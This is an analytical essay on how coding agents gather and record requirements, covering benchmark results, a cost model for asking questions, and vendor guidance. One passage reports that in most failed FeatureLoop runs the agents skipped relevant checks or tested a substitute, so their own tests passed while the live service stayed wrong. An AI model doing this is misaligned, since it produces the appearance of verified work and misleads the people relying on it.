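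*Programming by Chat* has far more data, with 74,998 messages from 11,579 sessions in code editors. Only 5.86 per cent of the messages asked for something new, while 24.84 per cent asked for changes to existing or unfinished code. Another 7.21 per cent redirected an assistant whose output ran but didn't do what the developer wanted. Tang and colleagues attribute this gradual specification to output that differs from what the developer meant and to requirements that change. Requirements change because the developer's goals shift or another part of the system changes. One developer, for instance, had added a field to the server and wanted the user interface to match.

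They don't report how much each source contributes, and neither source isolates unknown unknowns. A developer who corrects a misunderstanding already had an intention, so the discoveries must be among the requests for changes, mixed with requirements that the developer knew all along and was saving for later. The sessions are good evidence that requirements reach agents bit by bit, but a log of messages can't show when the developer first thought of each one.

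In the benchmark *PersonaCodeBench*, simulated users raise a total of 186 requirements while they review an agent's work. Some are limits that real people would know about before they wrote the first request. For example, a shop owner can't install software, and an analyst isn't allowed to create database indexes. Because Wang and colleagues fixed all 186 requirements in advance, the results show how well agents cope with requirements that arrive late, whether or not the user has just discovered them.

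### Does late information cost more?

*Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses FeatureLoop, a set of 61 tasks from 34 existing projects, to measure the effects of late information. Each task develops one feature in two to eight stages. In a drawing program, for instance, the user first gets a menu that creates connected shapes, and later asks for the connecting lines to reroute when someone drags a shape.

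Every stage adds requirements and cancels none. If *Qᵢ* is the set of requirement groups the user has introduced by stage *i*, the software *W* counts as correct at that stage when

$$C_i(W) = b(W)\cdot\mathbf{1}\left[\,\forall g \in Q_i:\ Z_g(W) = 1\,\right]$$

equals 1. Here *Z_g(W)* is 1 if the software passes the tests for group *g*, and *b(W)* is 1 if everything that worked before the task still works. An agent that reroutes the lines but breaks the menu scores 0.

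Twelve models attempted each task under three conditions, for a total of 2,196 runs. The starting code, the final requirements and the final tests were the same in all of them:

- Upfront: the agent receives all the requirements at once and has one session to build everything.
- Progressive: the agent receives an initial request and then the later requirements in a fixed order, continuing from its own code. The evaluator skips anything that already works.
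- Progressive with problem reports: the user also reports failures of stated requirements, and the agent gets up to two attempts per stage to repair them.

The table shows the percentage of tasks that ended with everything working, for four of the models and for all 12 together.

| Model | Upfront | Progressive | Progressive with problem reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0 | 68.9 | 72.1 |
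| Kimi K3 | 39.3 | 54.1 | 70.5 |
| Grok 4.6 | 27.9 | 37.7 | 63.9 |
| Hy3 | 21.3 | 32.8 | 36.1 |
| All 12 models | 40.3 | 51.6 | 64.1 |

Agents that knew everything from the start did worst with each of the 12 models, but they also worked on the code only once. Agents that received problem reports worked on it more than five times on average (the first request, 2.27 later requests and 2.35 reports). Agents in the progressive conditions also received the work in a sensible order, with each stage building on the previous one. Because of these differences, the result doesn't show that requesters should hold information back.

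To isolate the effect of timing, the researchers needed to test an agent that had the full specification but still worked in stages, with the same number of turns. Without that test, the most likely explanation is that agents do better in small steps. A requester who knows all the requirements can write them all down and still ask for one stage at a time.

Agents in *SWE-Clar* did worse when they could keep asking questions while they coded. They had to decide when to ask and what about, whereas in FeatureLoop each new request arrived complete, after the agent had finished its previous response. This difference may explain why the results seem to contradict each other.

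Late requirements caused problems even under these favourable conditions. When a request contained information the agent couldn't have had earlier, it implemented the new behaviour on its first response in 77.3 per cent of cases, sometimes while leaving earlier requirements unfinished. Of the requirements that had already passed and that the researchers rechecked, 11.4 per cent later failed.

Problem reports helped less than a user might hope. When a stage failed, the agent got everything working within its two repair attempts only 15.4 per cent of the time. In 20.9 per cent of the cases where it fixed a particular requirement, another stated requirement was still unmet. Allowing reports also raised the average number of tokens per run by 47.2 per cent.

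One cause of the final failures resembles the problem with leading zeros. In 75.3 per cent of the unsuccessful runs, the agent either skipped a relevant check of what the user would do or tested a substitute. For example, a routine for merging data could pass the agent's own test while the live service kept its old behaviour. These agents knew what to check because Feng and colleagues had stated the requirements. An agent that tests a substitute is even less likely to find a need that nobody has stated.

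The later requirements came from a script that the researchers based on public requests and the project's code, so nobody in the experiment thought of something new by looking at a draft. Of the 147 later requirement groups, 85 depended on information or discoveries that the agent couldn't have had earlier. Another 42 continued in a direction that earlier requests had supported, and for 16 of those the agent could have inferred the exact behaviour and built it early at little risk.

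The script also left out discoveries that overturn earlier work, which take the most effort to handle. For example, the owner might see the first export and realise that customers need a row for every item on an invoice, when the draft has one row per invoice. That would change the columns, the totals and most of the tests. FeatureLoop only adds requirements and never reverses them, so its figures probably understate the work such a change takes.

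### Cheap ways to see something early

If newly discovered needs take more work to meet as the code grows, the agent should show the owner something before building much, even if it isn't a program.

| What the owner looks at | What it can reveal | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Mock-up: a picture of the export button and its options | A missing choice, such as a date range | Anything that depends on the data |
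| Sample output: a file that a throwaway script makes from real invoices | Lost zeros, strange names, useless columns | Speed and side effects |
| Thin working version: a real button that exports one customer's invoices | Stopped reminders, slow downloads | Rare cases and failures |
| Several alternatives: one file with a row per invoice, another with a row per item | A choice the owner hadn't noticed | Any need that all the versions miss |

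The table is based on reasoning about how output reveals needs, and no experiment compared the four. For the invoice export, a sample file seems the best start, because most of the likely surprises are in the data. The agent should take the sample from awkward accounts, such as the oldest, the largest and one with refunds. Someone who does a customer's bookkeeping should open the file in their usual spreadsheet program. The surveyors would have needed a thin working version to carry on board, because a picture of a menu would have revealed little.

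Kwan and Berry distinguish throwaway prototypes, which a team discards once it understands the requirements, from evolutionary ones, which grow into the product. With an agent, discarding code wastes little effort, but the draft also looks finished very early, and Sarkar and Drosos found that vibe coding blurs the line between a prototype and the product. The 1982 prototyping teams scored low on robustness, so an owner who keeps the draft should ask for separate work on errors and unusual input. An impressive demonstration is little evidence that the software handles either.

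### Couldn't a good interviewer have asked?

An agent with a checklist for spreadsheet exports that covers leading zeros, date formats and special characters can raise such problems before anyone writes code. The interviews by Ferrari and colleagues support this, since talk alone uncovered some unknown unknowns.

Kwan and Berry describe an experiment at British Aerospace in which two teams specified the same security system. One team also used a formal language that made it spell out data and exceptions. That team asked the customer about 60 questions, and the other asked about 40. The teams differed more in what they asked about. The team using the formal language asked roughly 19 questions about data and 8 about exceptional conditions, while the other asked roughly 4 and 3 (converted from the reported percentages). A method that makes people fill in every case leads them to questions they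 would otherwise have missed, though here it took about 25 per cent more effort. Because there was only one team on each side, some of the difference may reflect who was on the teams.

A checklist works best for problems that many projects share. Lost zeros are common enough to be on one, and the owner can answer a question about them in a second. The surveyors' breaks for gas tests probably wouldn't be on any general list. A good interviewer might have learned about the breaks by asking a surveyor to describe the previous day hour by hour, though the developers had three days with 50 surveyors and didn't find out about them. An interviewer couldn't have asked the owner about the monthly email before anyone had thought of it.

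It makes sense to run through the checklist first, because asking a question takes less work than writing a draft. Otherwise the owner spends the first review on faults the agent could have predicted, and may not get to the ones it couldn't.

### When the first draft narrows the choice

The opposite objection is that a draft comes too early and limits what people can imagine. Sarkar and Drosos describe "context momentum", in which early output steers everything after it. One person building a currency application asked for historical exchange rates without saying he wanted a range of dates, and the AI system gave him a control for picking a single date. He found that good enough and carried on. When he later asked explicitly for a range in another part of the application, he again got a single date.

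The user had accepted less than he wanted because the draft already worked. The AI system had apparently treated its own earlier code as a pattern to follow, though this is the user's explanation and one video can't confirm it. A draft's influence isn't always bad, since the animated diagram also grew out of what the first draft happened to look like.

Starting a new session might help the agent, but only partly, because the old code is still in the repository. It doesn't help an owner who now thinks of the export as the file they first saw. Showing the owner alternatives helps more directly, provided they differ in something that would be hard to change later. Three files that differ only in their column headings would all have one row per invoice. Adding a file with one row per item gives the owner a choice between two structures, and the agent can produce both from the same three invoices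 before it writes the feature.

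## Choosing where each answer should go: costs and a worked example

Looking at sample files, answering a question, and adding a line to AGENTS.md each take the owner a few minutes. A team that used every channel for every gap would soon spend more time briefing the agent than the agent saves.

The repository is the best place to start, because searching it doesn't take up anyone's attention. If the answer isn't there, the next step is to work out who knows it, since asking anyone else won't help. Interrupting that person is worthwhile only if a wrong guess would do enough harm, and the answer is worth recording if it will stay true for a while.

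### When is a question worth asking?

A small calculation makes the trade-off easier to see. It is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's default choice is wrong, *L* the minutes of rework a wrong choice would cause, *a* the chance that asking produces a usable answer, and *c* the minutes a question costs the person who answers it. Guessing costs *pL* on average. Asking costs *c*, plus the same expected rework in the cases where no usable answer comes back:

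$$c + (1-a)\,p\,L < p\,L \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad a \times p \times L > c$$

The agent should ask when *a* × *p* × *L* exceeds *c*. Suppose the default on draft invoices has a 30 per cent chance of being wrong (*p*), a wrong choice takes 40 minutes to fix (*L*), the owner gives a usable answer 80 per cent of the time (*a*), and a question takes two minutes (*c*). Asking then saves an expected 0.8 × 0.3 × 40 = 9.6 minutes and takes 2 minutes. With the same *a*, *L* and *c*, asking is worthwhile whenever the default has more than about a 6 per cent chance of being wrong.

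The result is sensitive to *a*. Only 37 per cent of CLARITI's questions were answerable, and at that rate the gain falls to 4.4 minutes. If the agent runs overnight while the owner is asleep, *a* is zero until morning, so the agent does better to pick the easiest option to reverse and mention the choice in its final reply.

Putting several questions in one message lowers *c*. If most of the two minutes goes on switching attention, a second question in the same message might add only half a minute. But *a* falls as the list grows, because people answer the first few questions and skip the rest, so the agent should limit how many it sends at once.

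*p* is the hardest number to estimate. Agents are poor judges of how incomplete a request is, so a team would do better to count how often its reviewers have reversed that kind of choice. *L* also needs care when a mistake does harm that rework can't undo. If drafts reach customers, 40 minutes of programming won't take back the emails those customers send to the billing department. For destructive actions, such as deleting customer records, the agent should ask however small the product is.

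### When is an answer worth writing down?

An answer that will apply again can go in an instruction file, where it saves a question each time it is needed. It also takes time to write and maintain, and the agent reads it in every session, including the many where it is irrelevant. With *n* for the number of later uses, *w* for writing and upkeep, *T* for the number of tasks in which the agent loads the line, and *r* for the cost of reading it once, recording pays when

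$$n \times c > w + T \times r$$

Suppose a rule will save 12 questions over the next 60 tasks. At 2 minutes per question, that saves 12 × 2 = 24 minutes. If writing and maintaining the rule takes 10 minutes, and reading it takes the equivalent of 0.1 minutes per task, the total is 10 + 60 × 0.1 = 16 minutes. The net saving is 8 minutes, and the rule would break even if it saved 8 questions. The 0.1-minute figure is a guess for a single line. Gloaguen and colleagues measured whole files, and found that those written by developers raised costs by about 19 per cent.

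Narrowing a rule's scope reduces the time spent reading it. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes rules that load only when the agent works with matching files. If a rule about exports loads in 15 of the 60 tasks, the total time drops from 16 minutes to 11.5.

The calculation changes completely if the rule goes out of date. Let *s* be the expected number of times an agent follows the rule after it has stopped being true and before somebody corrects it. Each of those uses causes rework:

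$$n \times c > w + T \times r + s \times L$$

With the same numbers, the rule is worth having only if *s* is below 0.2, because the rule saves 8 minutes and a single outdated use wastes 40. The team can't expect the agent to notice that the rule is outdated, since the agents Xu and Wu tested followed outdated files in most of their choices.

This favours recording things that rarely change, and giving a reason or an end date with anything that might. A colleague can't tell when "Never rename columns in the invoice table" expires, but if the reason given is "The accountants' scripts read these columns", they can delete the rule once those scripts are gone. Claude Code can check its instruction files on request for contradictions and for references to files that no longer exist, but it can't tell that a rule is out of date because the accountants have bought new software.

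### Why an unknown unknown has no *p*

To estimate *p*, someone has to name a default and something that might be wrong with it. The owner can do that for drafts, but nobody can do it for the leading zeros because nobody has noticed there is a choice. Putting in a small number "for surprises" doesn't help, since the agent still wouldn't know what to ask.

The team can estimate how often its features bring surprises in general. Suppose three of its last ten did, each taking three hours more than if someone had caught it early, and opening a sample file would have caught one of the three. An early look would then save 0.3 × 1/3 × 180 = 18 minutes on average. If it takes the owner ten minutes, it is worth doing, even though the team doesn't know what it will find. By the same calculation, an early look would not be worthwhile for a change to one error message.

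### The invoice export, gap by gap

The table applies the procedure to the five gaps in the request. The numbers are again invented.

| Gap | What the agent finds in the repository | Gain from asking (minutes) | Cost of asking (minutes) | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft invoices | Two screens that treat drafts differently | 0.8 × 0.3 × 40 = 9.6 | 2 | Question, then task specification |
| Dislike of dependencies | A CSV writer in the language's standard library | Close to 0 | 2 | Use the standard library |
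| Amounts in cents | Dozens of calls to the formatting helper | 0.8 × 0.02 × 40 = 0.64 | 2 | Follow the code |
| Full history within two seconds | The largest history takes nine seconds | 0.6 × 0.5 × 180 = 54 | 10 | Question with options, then task specification |
| Leading zeros | Nothing | No estimate possible | – | Sample file |

The agent doesn't need to ask about dependencies here, because the standard library is acceptable whatever the answer. It suits an owner who dislikes added libraries, and an owner who doesn't mind them is unlikely to object. Looking for such an option before asking takes little effort, though there won't always be one. If the owner later asks for PDF invoices, the agent may have to choose between adding a library and writing several hundred lines of its own code, and then the question is worth the two minutes it takes. The answer belongs in the owner's personal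 file.

No one needs to send a message about the formatting helper either, as long as the agent searches the codebase before writing code. If agents keep missing the helper, the team can add a line to AGENTS.md saying where it is.

Asking about the two-second limit takes more effort because the owner has to think, and perhaps talk to the team that set it. That possibility is also why *a* is only 0.6. This is still the most valuable of the five questions, since building an immediate download and then replacing it with a file prepared in the background could take an afternoon.

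The owner receives one message with two questions and a sample file attached. If the sample includes a clearly marked draft invoice, the owner can answer the question about drafts by looking at it.

The procedure can still fail at the first step. If most files still call an outdated formatting helper, the agent will set *p* far too low. Recent changes to those files would be a better guide than the number of files.

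### One answer on the move

The owner's bookkeeper opens the sample in a spreadsheet program and sees invoice 417 where the printed copy has 000417. From here the answer can travel through all the channels:

1. **Reaction to output.** The bookkeeper reports the lost zeros. At this point the answer exists only in one conversation, and a new session won't have it.
2. **Task specification.** The owner and the agent agree that the export will write invoice numbers with a prefix, as INV-000417, which spreadsheet programs treat as text. The specification records this along with the reason.
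3. **Instruction file.** A month later another agent builds an export of credit notes and loses the zeros again. The team now knows the problem recurs, so it adds a rule for the exports folder that identifiers need a prefix.
4. **Automated test.** An agent overlooks the rule in a long session. The team writes a test that exports invoice 000417 and fails if INV-000417 is missing. The failure message explains why.

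Each move needs a new reason. The answer goes into the specification because somebody has to build what it describes, and into the instruction file because the same problem came up in a second task. It becomes a test because a written rule wasn't enough. If agents would break the rule one time in five, its 12 uses would lead to an average of 2.4 mistakes and 96 minutes of rework, so a test that takes half an hour to write soon saves time overall.

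The answer would probably have been lost if it had been left in the specification. *Agent Plans and the Task Artifact Gap* (2026), a blog post about a study of 85 plan files from GitHub, reports that most were short-lived and belonged to a single commit. Losing most of what a plan contains does no harm.

An OpenAI team has worked this way on a large scale, as Ryan Lopopolo describes in *Harness Engineering*, a post with the same title as the comparison of eleven coding agents. Over five months, three engineers and later seven had Codex write every line of an internal product, about a million lines. They turned review comments and bug reports into documentation, and when documentation wasn't enough, they turned the rule into code. Their custom linters print instructions for fixing each violation, so the agent reads a rule when it breaks it.

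The same team first tried a single large AGENTS.md, which crowded out the task and filled up with outdated rules. It now keeps a file of roughly 100 lines that points to other documents. A scheduled agent looks for documentation that no longer matches the code and proposes corrections. Lopopolo estimates that the team built the product in about a tenth of the time writing the code by hand would have taken. That estimate covers the whole way of working, so it doesn't show how much the documentation and linters contributed. Lopopolo also warns that the agents' current abilities depend heavily on this repository's structure and tools.

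Once the test exists, developers can delete the sentence in the instruction file or shorten it to a pointer. If they keep every copy, they have to update the specification, the instruction file and the test whenever the numbering scheme changes, and someone will forget one. An outdated test is at least easy to notice, because it fails when a developer makes a correct change.

An answer should move to the next channel only if that would prevent enough mistakes to justify the work. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) similarly recommends sending each kind of review check to the simplest mechanism that can carry it out. The decision on the two-second limit stays in the specification because it concerns one export. The dislike of dependencies stays in the owner's personal file unless the team adopts it. The warning about the accountants' scripts stays in AGENTS.md because no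 test in the repository can run those scripts. Someone still has to look at the exported file to judge whether its columns are useful to a bookkeeper, and a test would be a poor way to check this even if the question kept recurring.

### Conversation or writing: an older theory

In the 1980s, organisation researchers matched kinds of ignorance to kinds of communication. Daft and Lengel (1986), in *Organizational Information Requirements, Media Richness and Structural Design*, distinguish uncertainty, where information is missing, from equivocality, where a situation has several conflicting interpretations. They compare uncertainty to twenty questions, where each answer brings the player closer to the object, and equivocality to giving people contradictory instructions for a game or leaving them to invent one.

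A manager who wants to know why clerks are leaving can run a survey. When engineering, marketing and production disagree about the company's goals, no outside data will settle it, and the managers have to talk until they agree. Daft and Lengel therefore recommend different media for the two cases. They call a medium rich if it can change people's understanding quickly, and rank face-to-face talk highest, followed by the telephone, personal letters and memos, impersonal documents, and tables of numbers. Rich media allow immediate feedback and carry tone and gesture as well as words. Written media are good enough when everybody already agrees on what the question means.

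This is close to the division between a coding agent's channels. The decision on drafts is a missing value that a specification can supply, while the conflict over the two-second limit needs a conversation. Daft and Lengel also hold that an organisation resolves equivocality before it writes a rule, and the answer about leading zeros followed that order.

However, they describe equivocality both as not knowing whether a variable exists and as having conflicting views of a situation, and the difference matters here. The leading zeros fit only the first description, and the two-second limit fits only the second. Talking resolves the conflict over the limit, but the zeros may never come up.

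Experiments have given media richness theory little support. In *The Effect of Medium and Task on Dyadic Communication*, Kinney and Watson (1992) had pairs work face to face, by telephone and through typed messages on tasks with high and low equivocality, and found no support for the theory. *Testing Media Richness Theory in the New Media*, a later experiment with two-person teams, varied the number of cues and the speed of feedback. Participants noticed the differences in richness, but matching the medium to the task did not improve decision quality, decision speed or satisfaction. Media with fewer cues slowed teams down, but more on the less equivocal task, the reverse of what the theory implies.

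In *Computer-mediated communication to support distributed requirements elicitations and negotiations tasks*, Calefato, Damian and Lanubile (2011) compared face-to-face and typed communication for requirements work. They found that the medium did not affect group performance, though groups that communicated only by text took longer to reach common ground when negotiating requirements than when eliciting them. *On the Need for Mixed Media in Distributed Requirements Negotiations* (Lanubile, 2008) reports that written discussion settled questions of missing information, which left live meetings free for ambiguities. These findings partly support the theory and favour using both media.

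*Rethinking Media Richness* (Dennis and Valacich, 1999) suggests that it was a mistake to match a medium to a whole task. Every task involves both conveying information and converging on a shared meaning, which make different demands on a medium. The invoice export fits this view better than the original theory, since one feature needed a search, two questions and a sample file.

The ranking of media does not apply well to agents. An instruction file, a specification and a dialogue are all usually typed text, with no tone of voice or facial expression, so they differ mainly in how quickly feedback comes and how long the text lasts. The ranking also puts tables of numbers last, yet the bookkeeper found the lost zeros by looking at a table of invoice numbers. The advice to ask whether a fact is missing or the question itself is unsettled still applies. If two teams disagree about the limit,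 they have to settle it by talking to each other, and the agent can only help them prepare.

### What the vendors advise

Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, and OpenAI, which makes Codex, both publish advice on instruction files and planning. Anthropic's *Best practices* describes patterns that worked for its own teams and other engineers, and OpenAI's *Best practices* presents its advice as proven, but neither guide reports experiments. The last column of the table shows the recommendations that would follow from the cost comparison.

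| Decision | Anthropic | OpenAI | Cost comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to add a rule | The agent repeats a mistake, the user repeats a correction, a review finds missing knowledge, or a new colleague would need it | The agent makes the same mistake twice | Expected savings exceed writing, upkeep, reading and the risk of outdated use |
| What to leave out | Any line whose removal would cause no mistakes | Vague rules | Anything the agent reliably finds in the repository |
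| When to plan first | The approach is uncertain, several files change, or the code is unfamiliar | The task is complex, ambiguous or hard to describe | A wrong start is likely and expensive |
| When to skip the plan | One sentence could describe the change | No specific rule | The default is probably right or easy to reverse |

The vendors' advice to write a rule after the second mistake is a good shortcut for mistakes, but less good for questions that are quick to answer. A rule takes 16 minutes, so it breaks even after eight uses if each use saves a two-minute question. If it prevents a 40-minute mistake instead, one use is enough. Two occurrences are also reasonable evidence that there will be a third.

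The conditions for planning are rough signs of a high *p* or a high *L*. Neither guide covers whether the user can answer or whether somebody else holds the answer, and a question about the two-second limit could fail for either reason. Both suggest having the agent interview the user about a large or vague idea. Anthropic recommends turning the interview into a specification and building from it in a fresh session, so the agent starts with the agreed text and none of the discarded ideas. It also recommends that the specification name the files involved, state what is out of scope and end with a check that the feature works.

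A plan can look right and still produce the wrong export. UT Austin's course slides, *Coding agent fundamentals*, separate approving the plan from approving the result, and advise deciding before any code exists what evidence is needed to accept the result. For the export, that evidence could be the bookkeeper opening the finished file.

An instruction file can also control when the agent uses another channel. OpenAI's *Using PLANS.md for multi-hour problem solving* adds a section to AGENTS.md that specifies when the agent must write a plan. The billing team could add a similar section that requires the agent to ask before any change to the invoice table, but not about every export.

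Lopopolo's team, by contrast, avoids holding up changes because "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive." The calculation supports this when those assumptions hold. If a correction takes 5 minutes instead of 40, asking saves only 1.2 minutes and takes 2. Lopopolo adds that this approach would be irresponsible where agents produce less code. It would be just as risky where a mistake reaches customers before anyone corrects it.

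Claude Code treats CLAUDE.md as context that the agent may not follow, so Anthropic recommends using hooks (scripts that run automatically at fixed points) for anything that must happen every time. A hook can stop the agent from finishing until a check passes, but after eight consecutive blocks the agent can finish even if the check still fails. The billing team should therefore also run its test on the server before merging.

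The vendors differ on what happens when personal and project rules conflict. In OpenAI's guide, the file closest to the working folder takes priority. In Claude Code, a project rule loads after a personal one but doesn't override it, and the agent may follow either. So if AGENTS.md names a library that every export must use, the agent could use it in one session and avoid it in the next because the owner dislikes dependencies.

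The choice of personal file matters too. Claude Code offers CLAUDE.local.md for private notes on a single project, but by default it reads AGENTS.md only if it finds no CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md in the working folder or above it. In a project that relies on AGENTS.md, an owner who adds a private note about dependencies could unintentionally stop their agent from loading the team's conventions. The personal file in the user's home folder doesn't have this effect, and a setting makes Claude Code read AGENTS.md alongside the CLAUDE files.
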